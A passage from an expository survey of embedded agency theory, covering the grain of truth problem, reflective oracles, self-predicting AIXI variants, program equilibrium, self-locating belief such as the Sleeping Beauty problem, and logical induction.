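So far, Alice and Bob know each other's programs. More realistically, they would start with a prior over possible strategies and learn from experience. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium in a game that repeats forever, if each player's prior has a grain of truth and each chooses the best reply to their own beliefs. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the other player's actual strategy a positive probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

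Small solutions are easy to find. Suppose that every day, each of two neighbours can pay 1 point to give the other 2. One solution is the set of strategies "help until day t or until the other fails to help, then never help again", for every t including infinity. If a player expects the neighbour to use a strategy from this set, the best reply is to help until the neighbour seems likely to stop soon and then stop for good, a strategy that is also in the set. But adding "do whatever the other did yesterday" breaks the solution, because the best reply may then be outside the set. Adding the missing reply doesn't fix this because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best reply, which may also be missing.

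Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use the set of all strategies that a probabilistic program with a reflective oracle can compute. This includes every ordinary computable strategy. The argument that it also includes the best replies has four steps:

1. Every program defines a complete strategy, because the oracle fills in the probabilities of programs that may not halt.
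2. A weighted mixture of all these strategies, which represents a player's beliefs, is itself computable with the oracle.
3. The player can estimate the value of each action as precisely as necessary, because distant rewards count for less and less.
4. One call to the oracle picks the better action.

The last step needs the oracle because of ties. A player can't tell from estimates, however precise, whether two values are equal or just very close, so a program that kept estimating until one was clearly higher might never stop.

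A grain of truth doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour if the players don't know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly choose a side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always chooses heads, so player 2 wins only a third of the time. Either could win every round by changing strategy. But each player's prior gives a high probability to never winning again after any change, so neither makes a change and discovers that this belief is false.

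Thompson sampling avoids the trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough to correct such priors. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in any computable game use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches one, even if they didn't know the game at the start.

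In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They write that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, did not fully state or prove a solution. With their solution, players who choose best replies approach a Nash equilibrium without Thompson sampling.

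This seems to conflict with earlier proofs that no solution exists. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if a small random number is added to each payoff, two actions almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players of the coin game then never randomise, so they either fail to predict each other or miss an easy win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that payoffs can't be changed by arbitrary real numbers in their setting, because it has only countably many programs. The oracle can also produce exact ties, because it fills in the probabilities of programs that never halt, and these affect the players' beliefs. The solution therefore depends on the oracle's freedom to choose these probabilities, which also makes its answers partly arbitrary.

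It also requires all the players to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though perhaps reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Reflective oracles can differ greatly. Any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, becomes computable with some reflective oracle, which assigns those probabilities to a program that never halts. Distributions that an ordinary program can estimate to any chosen precision are computable with every reflective oracle, but it is an open question whether any others are.

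### Computable only in the limit

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Suppose a program could estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The sprinkler controller could then run this program on the question about itself, instead of asking the oracle, and do the opposite of the more likely answer. Because this involves no randomness, the controller either always opens the valve or never does, so the oracle's answer must be certain. An estimate to within 1/3 is enough to identify that answer, and the controller then makes it false, so no such program can exist.

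Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is nevertheless computable in the limit, meaning that for each query, a program can produce estimates that converge to the correct answer. The program builds a table in stages. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries in some fixed order, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The program runs the machines in those queries for k steps and rejects the table if it already breaks a rule. Otherwise it looks for an acceptable table at the next stage that refines this one. If there is none, it goes back and tries a different table.

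Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program revises each part of its answer only finitely many times before that part settles. An agent can stop the program at any time and use the current table. But there is no general way to know whether an entry will change again, so the agent never knows how accurate its answers are. The number of possible tables also grows quickly, exceeding 10³⁰ at stage 10, although the search doesn't need to visit them all. If Alice and Bob stop their searches at different times, they may be using different tables, which undermines the assumption that they share an oracle.

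Finding consistent answers to a small, closed set of queries takes a finite amount of computation. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn n queries, each about a program that makes at most B calls to the oracle, into a game with n(2B + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives consistent answers to the queries. For example, two programs that each make one query about the other need a game with six players. The programs can't make queries outside the set, so this method doesn't extend to an agent with an open-ended prior.

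### Asking a universal predictor about itself

A simpler approach would be to use one very general predictor for everything, including the agent's own actions. The natural candidate is Solomonoff induction, which predicts any computable sequence well by mixing the predictions of all programs and giving the most weight to the shortest. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history of actions and observations.

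Their test case is a world that copies each action back to the agent as its next observation, like a lamp that lights whenever the sprinkler valve opens. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never fully learns this rule. No matter how long the record is, at some later step the predictor will give the correct lamp reading a probability below some fixed number less than one. The standard version of AIXI, which predicts only observations and takes its actions as given, does not have this problem.

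The predictor's general guarantee doesn't apply because AIXI is harder to compute than any program in its mixture, so the mixture may contain no program that describes its choices correctly. The mixture also includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next lamp reading may add up to less than one. The missing probability goes to the output stopping, not to the wrong reading. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the predictor learns any deterministic world, including this one. Whether rescaling also works for worlds with chance events is an open question.

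The failure is less alarming because Wyeth and Hutter chose the actions adversarially, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence itself. They consider AIXI with a reflective oracle a better solution because its hypotheses include its own behaviour.

### Universes that include the agent

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks only one step ahead and uses a separate model of itself to predict everything it will do afterwards. This approach works only if the agent's actual strategy is among those it considers, which the original proposal didn't establish. Wyeth and colleagues prove that reflective oracles provide a set of strategies that meets this condition.

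Meulemans and colleagues combine the two models. Each hypothesis in their framework is a universe, a single probability distribution over the agent's alternating actions and observations. The agent updates its beliefs about universes after each action and each observation. Its mixture of universes gives it a self-model, which predicts its next action, and a model of its surroundings, which predicts the next observation after each possible action.

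An agent's own choice can then be evidence about other agents. Suppose the two neighbours meet only once, and one of them gives probability s to universes in which the other runs the same program and so makes the same choice. In the remaining universes, the two choices are unrelated. By helping, the agent loses 1 point but raises its expected gain by 2s, so it helps if s is above 1/2. This agent follows evidential decision theory, which means it chooses the action it would most like to learn it had taken. An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only the effects of its action, so it never helps, because its choice doesn't affect the other's. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues are causal and therefore play Nash equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible, so the cooperation doesn't follow from self-prediction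 alone.

They do give a reason to expect s to be high in some cases. A universe in which two agents share code has a shorter description than one in which they share none, because the shared code needs to appear only once. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore treats the agent's behaviour as evidence about other agents from the start.

The central result on prediction assumes a grain of truth. Let υ be the actual universe, which includes the agent, and let ρ be the agent's mixture. The condition is that there is a constant C above zero such that, for every history h,

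ρ(h) ≥ C × υ(h)

The mixture satisfies this whenever υ is one of its hypotheses, with C equal to υ's prior probability. Meulemans and colleagues then apply a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins to show that, with probability one, the agent's predictions about the entire future converge to those of υ, so that the largest error in the probability of any future event shrinks to zero. C also limits the total prediction loss while the agent learns. If the prior probability of υ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture assigns every history at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times its true probability, so the agent's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that of perfect predictions.

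Because υ contains the agent and everyone else, the theorem covers the agent's own actions and those of others who are learning about it at the same time. If every agent has a grain of truth, they all end up predicting themselves and each other correctly, with no bottom level to the recursion. The result concerns only what actually happens, so an agent may still be wrong about what would follow from actions it never takes, like the coin players who never tried a new strategy. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove convergence only to what they call a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent plays nearly the best reply to its own beliefs. Agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead need a further technical condition, which fails for Solomonoff mixtures. Agents that keep extending their planning horizon don't need this condition.

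The remaining task is to find a set of universes that includes all the computable ones as well as those containing agents who reason about this same set. Reflective oracles can supply one, but Meulemans and colleagues dislike that these oracles assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt. They instead introduce the reflective universal inductor, a mixture ρ over all programs that can consult an oracle. The oracle only answers questions about whether ρ's probability that the next bit is b, after the sequence x, is above p.

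The definition is circular because the oracle's answers depend on ρ, which depends on what the programs output, which depends on the oracle's answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists if each program, before producing each bit, sets a limit on its number of oracle calls without consulting the oracle, and then keeps to it. The resulting set of universes includes every computable one and satisfies the grain of truth condition for agents that use ρ to predict.

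ρ is closer to Solomonoff's original mixture because programs that run forever contribute nothing to it. It also resembles current AI systems, which use one learned model to predict both actions and observations. But all agents that use the inductor must have the same prior, whereas a reflective oracle lets them have different ones. The limit on calls also means that these agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

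### Stopping at random

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a method that an ordinary computer can run. Two players submit programs that can read each other's text. In the helping game, Oesterheld's program helps with a small probability e and otherwise does whatever the other program does when it plays against this one:

```
fair(other) = if flip(e) then help else other(fair)
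```

When two copies meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until a coin flip ends the chain. This is "f returns f", except that a coin flip can make f return true instead of calling itself again. The chain therefore ends with probability one, and both players help.

Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Suppose that a rival program helps with probability c. It then receives help with probability e + (1 − e)c, and its average gain is

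2(e + (1 − e)c) − c = 2e + (1 − 2e)c

When e is 0.01, a program that never helps gains 0.02 points, and one that always helps gains 1. An earlier program by Moshe Tennenholtz also cooperates, but only with an exact copy of itself, so changing a single character would end the cooperation. Oesterheld's program responds only to what the other program does.

Random stopping also removes the error that a depth limit causes, because the simulated Bob runs the same program as the real one and so chooses each bar with the same probability. Suppose that in the chase between the two bars, each agent has a 0.01 probability of going to the Crown without simulating the other. Otherwise, Alice copies a simulated Bob, and Bob does the opposite of a simulated Alice. Alice then chooses the Crown with probability 0.505 and Bob with probability 0.500, very close to the equilibrium at 1/2.

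The players must have each other's programs, which Meulemans and colleagues' agents don't need because they learn from behaviour. When several outcomes are consistent, the default action determines which one occurs. If both players default to refusing, neither ever helps. If one defaults to helping and the other to refusing, each helps about half the time. The choice of default is still arbitrary, but it is visible in the text of the program.

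A small value of e works only because each player runs one simulation. If each of three players simulates both of the others, the calls multiply like the shoots of the plant, and the program is certain to halt only if e is at least 1/2. Two players have the same problem if they need more than one simulation to make a decision. With m simulations at each level, e has to be at least 1 − 1/m. If players estimated each other's probabilities from ten simulations, they would have to use their default action at least 90% of the time, so they would mostly be estimating how often the other player follows the default.

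## How does an agent find its own place in the model?

The sprinkler controller never had to work out which machine in its model was the controller, and Alice never had to work out whether she was Alice or Bob, because the programmer had written the answer into the model. A model of the world from outside describes every room, tape and person, but not which of them is the agent using the model. Self-location is the task of finding this out. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) points out that people can be uncertain about where or when they are in the world as well as about what the world is like. The two are connected, because an agent learns about the world only from the evidence that reaches it in one place.

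### An endless corridor

Imagine a corridor of numbered rooms that starts at room 1 and never ends. Each room holds one observer, who can see only that room. Either most of the rooms are red or most of them are white:

```
mostly_red = flip(0.5)
red        = mem(room -> flip(if mostly_red then 0.9 else 0.1))
```

Suppose an agent in one of these rooms sees that its room is red, and conditions on the statement "some room holds an observer who sees red". In a corridor of N rooms, this statement has probability 1 − 0.1ᴺ if most rooms are red and 1 − 0.9ᴺ if most are white. Conditioning on it raises the probability of `mostly_red` from 0.5 to 0.9 with one room, but only to 0.61 with ten rooms and 0.50001 with a hundred. In the endless corridor, the statement has probability one under both hypotheses, so the probability of `mostly_red` stays at 0.5.

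Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes the same problem in science. In a large enough universe, some observer has made a misleading measurement of any given quantity, so the fact that somebody got a certain reading is no evidence that the reading is correct.

The agent does better to condition on "the room at my address is red". The joint probability of this statement and the first hypothesis is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and its joint probability with the second is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability of `mostly_red` therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, however long the corridor is.

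The first kind of evidence can also keep a program from finishing. To check whether some room is red, the program has to look through the rooms in order, and it stops only if it finds a red one. Under the two hypotheses above it always finds one, after about 1.1 rooms on average in a mostly red corridor and 10 in a mostly white one. But suppose we add a third hypothesis, that every room is white, and give each of the three a probability of 1/3. The evidence should rule out the new hypothesis, but in an all-white corridor the search never ends, so the program can never discard that run. Computing upper and lower bounds doesn't help, because however far the program searches, it can't rule out a red room further along. Its bounds on the probability of the all-white hypothesis therefore never become narrower than 0 to 1/3.

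More detailed evidence makes the search longer, even when the search is certain to succeed. To find an observer who has recorded a particular sequence of 100 fair coin flips, the program has to check about 10³⁰ rooms on average, whereas it needs to check only one room to answer a question about one address.

### A fixed address

The simplest fix is to write the agent's address into the model. In the corridor, the programmer can choose any room number because, under each hypothesis, all rooms have the same chance of being red. Observing room 1 therefore gives the same answer as observing room 12.

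The programmer's choice of room matters when the rooms differ. Suppose one hypothesis says rooms 1 to 7 are red and the others white, and a second says the opposite. An agent that sees red would become certain of the first hypothesis if the programmer had put it in room 1, but of the second if the programmer had put it in room 12.

An agent may also be wrong about its address without being able to tell. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose memories are part of the environment, so the environment can change them. In one of their environments, the agent's record grows normally for, say, 100 steps. The environment then deletes the last 50 steps and replaces the final remaining observation with a different one, and the cycle repeats. The record always looks genuine, because every action in it is one the agent would have taken. But after a million steps,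 an agent that used the record's length as a clock would count only about 500,000.

### A prior over addresses

An agent that doesn't know its address can treat the address as one more random choice and give each possibility a prior probability. Because the corridor is endless, the rooms can't all have the same probability. The probabilities must sum to 1, but equal ones would sum to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise.

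This program writes a room number in binary, one digit at a time, and stops after each digit with probability 1/2:

```
extend(n) = if flip(0.5) then n else extend(2n + bit())
here      = extend(1)
score(if red(here) then 1 else 0)
```

Here `bit()` is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Room 1 has probability 1/2, rooms 2 and 3 have 1/8 each, and rooms 4 to 7 have 1/32 each. A room whose number has k binary digits has probability 2^−(2k−1), so room one million has a probability of about 1 in 550 billion. The program halts with probability one, and the machine generates only the chosen room. In the original corridor, the probability of `mostly_red` again rises to 0.9.

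When the rooms differ, however, the answer depends on the prior. For the two earlier hypotheses about rooms 1 to 7, the probability of the first after the agent sees red equals the prior probability of being in one of those seven rooms. That is 7/8 with the program above, 0.992 if each room is half as likely as the one before it, and 0.000007 if the prior is spread evenly over the first million rooms. Seeing red doesn't help the agent choose among these priors.

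Orseau and Ring apply such a prior to time. Their agent knows its present memory m but not how many steps have passed, and the same memory may recur infinitely often. They define the probability of m as

P(m) = Σ_q w(q) × (1/Γ) × Σ_t γ(t)

where w(q) is the prior probability of world q, γ(t) is the weight of step t, and Γ is the sum of all the weights. The second sum includes only the steps at which q produces m. A world that produces m at every step gives it probability 1. A world that runs through all possible memories, one at a time, gives m only the share of the weight that belongs to the single step at which it appears.

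Orseau and Ring suggest the weights 2^−K(t), where K(t) is the algorithmic complexity of the number t. They describe this as the closest one can get to a uniform weighting. It gives more weight to numbers with short descriptions, such as a million, than to most of their neighbours. No program can compute K(t) for every t, so an agent would need an approximation. The value of K(t) also depends on the programming language. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities.

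Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) gives another reason to use description length. Physical theories have come to describe ever larger worlds, and Hutter argues that beyond a certain point this makes them worse at prediction, until they predict nothing. He therefore counts the description of the observer's location as part of the theory. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states the resulting rule, which is to choose the theory with the shortest combined description of the world and the observer's location in it.

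For example, a very short program can produce every possible sequence of room colours, so its output contains everything the agent has seen. But specifying where the agent's record occurs in that output takes about as much information as writing the record down, so describing the record by program and address saves nothing. A world with a real pattern in its colours needs a slightly longer program, but the agent's address in it can be short.

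### Conditioning on everything one remembers

Neal proposes a method without addresses, called full non-indexical conditioning. An agent should condition on the fact that someone in the universe has exactly its memories, in full detail, and ignore the fact that this someone is itself. This evidence resembles the useless evidence that some room is red, but it is more detailed.

In Neal's example, an experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. Each subject sits alone in a room and flips a coin three times. You are a subject, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on somebody having recorded this sequence, the probability that you are the only subject falls from 0.05 to 0.0093, and the probability of 20 subjects rises to 0.069. Neal considers this wrong for two reasons. You had to record some sequence, so which one you got shouldn't change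 your beliefs about the number of subjects. The experimenters also recruited you, which should favour large experiments more strongly than this.

You also know other things about yourself, such as your age and your taste in music. A given subject has some tiny probability ε of matching all of them. With n subjects, the probability that one of them matches and also records your sequence is almost exactly n × ε/8. The factor ε/8 is the same for every n and cancels, so the probability of n subjects is n/210, the same answer you get by reasoning about yourself in particular. It ranges from 0.0048 for one subject to 0.095 for twenty.

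The method works in the corridor as long as the corridor isn't too long. Let M be the average number of observers who share all of the agent's memories apart from the colour of the room. If such matches are rare and independent, the probability that at least one of these observers sees red is 1 − e^(−0.9M) under the first hypothesis and 1 − e^(−0.1M) under the second:

| Average number of matching observers (M) | Probability of `mostly_red` |
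|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.862 |
| 10 | 0.613 |
| 100 | 0.50001 |

In the endless corridor M is infinite, and the agent is back at 0.5. Neal accepts that the method stops working in an infinite universe, because someone with your memories exists there with probability one whatever else is true. His interim solution is to ignore the infinity. A universe would have to be vastly larger than the part we can see to be likely to contain a second person with exactly your memories, and each new memory makes the required size much larger.

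That position is reasonable for a cosmologist but awkward for a programmer, who can write an endless corridor in two lines but would then have to cut it off by hand. Cutting it off does no harm to the question about colour, provided that M stays far below one. But a program that applied the method literally would still have to search for a matching observer, and that search is hopeless at the level of detail the method needs to be accurate.

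Neal's method also favours worlds with more observers. If one theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species, another predicts ten, and the ordinary evidence is balanced, the method makes the first theory a trillion times more likely, so almost no experiment could overturn it. Neal defends this result when the theories differ in how densely observers occur, but he thinks the example supports no clear conclusion when they differ in the size of the universe.

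### Two programs for Sleeping Beauty

The usual test case for self-location is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga's paper describes. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget the first waking. She knows all of this. When she wakes, what probability should she give to the coin having landed heads?

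We can write her situation as a program in two ways, where `either` picks one of two values with equal probability. The first program picks a world and then a day on which Beauty is awake in it:

```
heads = flip(0.5)
day   = if heads then Monday else either(Monday, Tuesday)
```

The second picks the coin and the day independently, then discards the case in which she would be asleep:

```
heads = flip(0.5)
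day   = either(Monday, Tuesday)
if heads and day = Tuesday then score(0)
```

In the first program, heads has probability 1/2. In the second, three equally likely cases remain, and heads has probability 1/3. Kjellerstrand's program *Sleeping beauty problem in Picat* gets both answers from one simulation of 20,000 experiments. Heads accounted for 50.0% of the experiments but 33.4% of the wakings. *Sleeping Beauty's Credences* (2022) likewise traces the disagreement to different modelling assumptions, and uses only ordinary conditioning, with no special rule for self-location.

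Neal argues that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. Suppose someone tells her that it is Monday. In the first program, Monday has probability 3/4 (*Anthropic decision theory*, 2011), so learning this raises the probability of heads to 2/3. But she has only had a normal night's sleep, and the experimenters don't need the result until Monday night, so she may be predicting a fair coin that nobody has flipped yet. The second program gives 1/2. Neal also imagines a prince who shares Beauty's room, takes the same drug and wakes on both days whatever the coin shows. When he sees that she is awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, by the same reasoning as in the second program. Beauty has the same information, so she has no reason to disagree.

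Randall (2018), in *Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics*, defends 1/2 by asking which events generate the possibilities. If a machine makes three physical copies of a person and shows a dead cat to two of them and a live cat to the third, Randall counts copies and gives the live cat a probability of 1/3. In Beauty's case, only the coin generates different worlds. The drug makes her forget, but it doesn't add to her uncertainty about how the world works, so she should choose a world first and then a day. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both answers and proposes a hybrid.

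Neal's objections to the first program seem strong, but the second program shares the drawback of favouring worlds with more observers. Lazy evaluation gives no reason to prefer either program. Both halt immediately, and a lazy machine can also run a model with a fixed address or any computable prior over addresses. The only thing it can't do is finish a search through an endless world that contains no match. The programmer has to choose among the repairs as part of writing the model.

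### Several exact copies

Demski and Garrabrant note that an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it. If it does, the agent no longer has one well-defined place where information comes in and actions go out. Suppose that room 3 is red, room 700 is white, and the observers in these rooms have identical memories and have not yet looked at the walls. Even if both observers knew all of this, neither could tell which colour it was about to see.

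If the agent treats the two copies alike, the probability of red is 1/2. With the prior that builds addresses from binary digits, room 3 has probability 2⁻³ and room 700 has 2⁻¹⁹. The agent would then consider red 65,536 times as likely as white, only because the programmer started numbering the rooms from one end of the corridor.

An agent can't treat all its copies equally if there are infinitely many. Suppose there is one copy in every room, with odd-numbered rooms red and even-numbered rooms white. If the agent counts the rooms in order, half of the copies are in red rooms. If it counts two odd rooms for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), it still reaches every room eventually, but two thirds of the copies are in red rooms.

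Neal's method has a different difficulty with exact copies, because it uses only the fact that someone with the agent's memories exists, so a second such person makes no difference. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, it gives heads a probability of 1/3 because Beauty's two wakings after tails are never quite the same. A fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday, so tails gives her two chances to have her exact experience. If the fly's direction were the only possible difference, and each direction had probability 1/2, her experience would occur with probability 1/2 after heads and 3/4 after tails, so heads would have probability 0.4. Without the fly, the two wakings would be identical, and heads would have probability 1/2. Neal replies that identical wakings are arguably impossible. They are easy to produce in a program, though, where two observers with the same few bits of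 memory are exact copies.

Copies can also occur one after another. Orseau and Ring describe a world that keeps restoring the agent's memory to the same state. From the third step on, it gives a reward only if the agent's action differs from its action at the second step. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it never gets the reward. With two actions, an agent that flips a coin at each step gets the reward half the time. If a programmer memoized the agent's choice with its memory as the argument, all the copies would share one flip and the advantage would disappear, so the program has to store a separate flip for each step.

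### Finding the agent among the bits

The corridor makes one part of the problem too easy, because `red(here)` already expresses what the observer sees. A model built from physics has variables for particles or grid cells, but none for seeing red, so the agent needs a rule specifying which states of which particles or cells amount to its seeing red.

Soares explains that Solomonoff induction, the standard theory of prediction, avoids this problem because each hypothesis is a machine that writes the agent's observations on an output tape, one bit per turn, so they don't have to be found. For an agent inside the world, Soares lists several open questions, including what it means for a Turing machine to embed an algorithm and how to locate the agent in an environment that embeds it. An answer would probably also show how an agent's existence should affect its beliefs.

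Hutter's rule covers part of this, because the observer's location includes instructions for extracting the observer's experience from the world, and the rule penalizes long instructions. Without that penalty, one could find any experience in any world by storing the experience in the instructions. But the penalty doesn't determine which of two equally short sets of instructions is right.

The agent's location also matters for action. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one. It can get all ten by solving a very long computation, but the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent's hardware. To predict whether this will happen, a model has to identify the part of the world that does the agent's thinking, not only an address for its observations.

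*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes furthest in removing the boundary between agent and world. In its final model, the environment performs all the agent's computations, and the agent is only a set of bits on one of the environment's tapes. The paper also describes a version in the Game of Life, where the agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. The agent scores a point for every step the heart survives, so it may have to avoid gliders, patterns that travel across the grid and could destroy it.

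A fixed address would soon fail in this world, because the agent and its heart may drift away from the cells where they started. Orseau and Ring say that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear. Their framework lets us ask who the agent is, where it ends, and which worlds are most likely to have produced a given set of bits, but they don't answer these questions there.

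Soares finds that the model does little to clarify the problem, because it starts from a probability distribution that already contains all one's beliefs about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures every difficulty of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

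## What should an agent believe about the parts it has not computed?

Lazy evaluation lets an agent put off a computation, but it doesn't supply a belief about the result in the meantime. If the computation is a coin flip, the agent can use the probability written in the program. For example, the sprinkler program contains `flip(0.1)` for next Tuesday, so an agent can believe with probability 0.1 that the sprinkler will be on that day. But the program and its earlier random choices already determine the values of other unevaluated parts, even though the agent hasn't worked them out.

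Suppose a neighbour offers the gardener a ticket for 20 cents. It pays a dollar if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7, and the offer ends at noon:

```
digit  = decimal_digit_of_pi(10^100)
payoff = if digit = 7 then 1.00 else 0
```

A lazy machine stores the first line as a suspended computation, and no known method could finish it by noon. Because the line makes no random choice, the probability that the digit is a 7 is either 0 or 1, and the agent can find out which only by computing the digit. Partially expanding the program doesn't help, because the lower bound on the probability stays at 0 and the upper bound at 1 until the computation ends.

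*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) calls this logical uncertainty. Unlike uncertainty about a hidden coin, it shrinks when the agent thinks for longer, even without new observations. The paper shows that ordinary probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. In logic, a true statement is implied by every statement, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

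Most people would give 7 a probability of about 10% and refuse the ticket, because it would be worth only 10 cents on average. A programmer can get the same probability by replacing the slow line with a random digit from 0 to 9. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), many attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality similarly assign probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations. But suppose a second ticket describes the same digit by a different formula. If each formula gets its own random digit, the two digits match with probability 0.1, although the formulas always give the same answer. The agent needs probabilities that reflect such connections, preferably before it has proved them.

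### Prices for unproved statements

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Each day, a slow theorem prover publishes more theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices, and the time a trader can spend computing its day-n trades grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

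A trader exploits the market if, across the worlds that the published theorems have not yet ruled out, its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents on every share once the prover has published the theorem. Prices that no such trader can exploit form a logical inductor.

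A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Consider the ten statements about the gardener's digit, from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9". If their prices add up to 90 cents, a trader can buy one share in each and gain 10 cents, whatever the digit is. A trader could repeat this for digit after digit, so in a logical inductor the total price of each new set of ten approaches a dollar. If two formulas describe the same digit, a trader can likewise profit by buying the cheaper shares and selling the more expensive ones.

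Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. Each day it combines a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, into one firm. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain never reaches a dollar, so no trader in it can exploit the market.

The search always succeeds because trades must change continuously with prices. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" would have no stable price. They would buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, where it is false. With continuous trades, there must be a price in between at which they do neither. Random answers serve the same purpose in a reflective oracle.

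Now suppose the neighbour sells a new ticket every day, each about a digit much further along than the last, and that a tenth of these digits are 7s but no trader can find a pattern in them. If the tickets kept selling for 8 cents, a trader could buy a hundred for $8 and get back about $10. The trader would keep the possible losses small by holding at most one unsettled ticket at a time. So the prices of new tickets must approach 10 cents. A ticket's price moves to zero or a dollar only when the prover settles its digit.

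When statements follow a pattern, their prices can become accurate before the proofs arrive. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, but have a running time that grows rapidly with its input. The prover can confirm the output for input n only by running the program, which may finish long after day n. But the price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches a dollar as n grows. For statements that the prover can never prove or disprove, such as some claims that a machine runs forever, the price converges to a value strictly between zero and a dollar. An agent can therefore assign probabilities even to questions that no general method answers.

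### No guarantee by noon

These results describe the long run. "The price approaches 10 cents" means that for any error ε, there is some day N after which the error stays below ε, but N can be arbitrarily large. *Logical Induction* also proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A logical inductor could therefore price the gardener's ticket at 99 cents every day until the deadline.

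No analysis could supply a general deadline. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement and every ε, a day after which the price must be above 1 − ε if the statement is a theorem. A price at or below 1 − ε after that day would then show that the statement is not a theorem. The price of a statement with no proof settles below a dollar, so a search over every ε would eventually find such a price. We could therefore recognise every non-theorem, which no procedure can do in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs.

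A logical inductor also cannot concentrate on the gardener's ticket instead of some other statement. Garrabrant and colleagues present their algorithm as a theoretical ideal, like Solomonoff induction, and describe its running time as abysmal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists effective estimates of how much computation a task needs as one of the improvements still to be made.

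*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. The agent faces a series of choices, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. Hypotheses predict rewards for particular choices, and the agent has to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predicted rewards are delivered. An agent that is offered many tickets would learn to refuse them at 20 cents. But "infinitely often" is again a long-run condition, so it doesn't constrain any one decision.

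More recent work applies these ideas but does not remove that weakness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers programs that cooperate only if they can prove, within a fixed budget, that the other player will cooperate too. Such a program treats an unfinished search as a no. A logical inductor's price would give it a degree of confidence while the search continued, but no guarantee about that price on any particular day.

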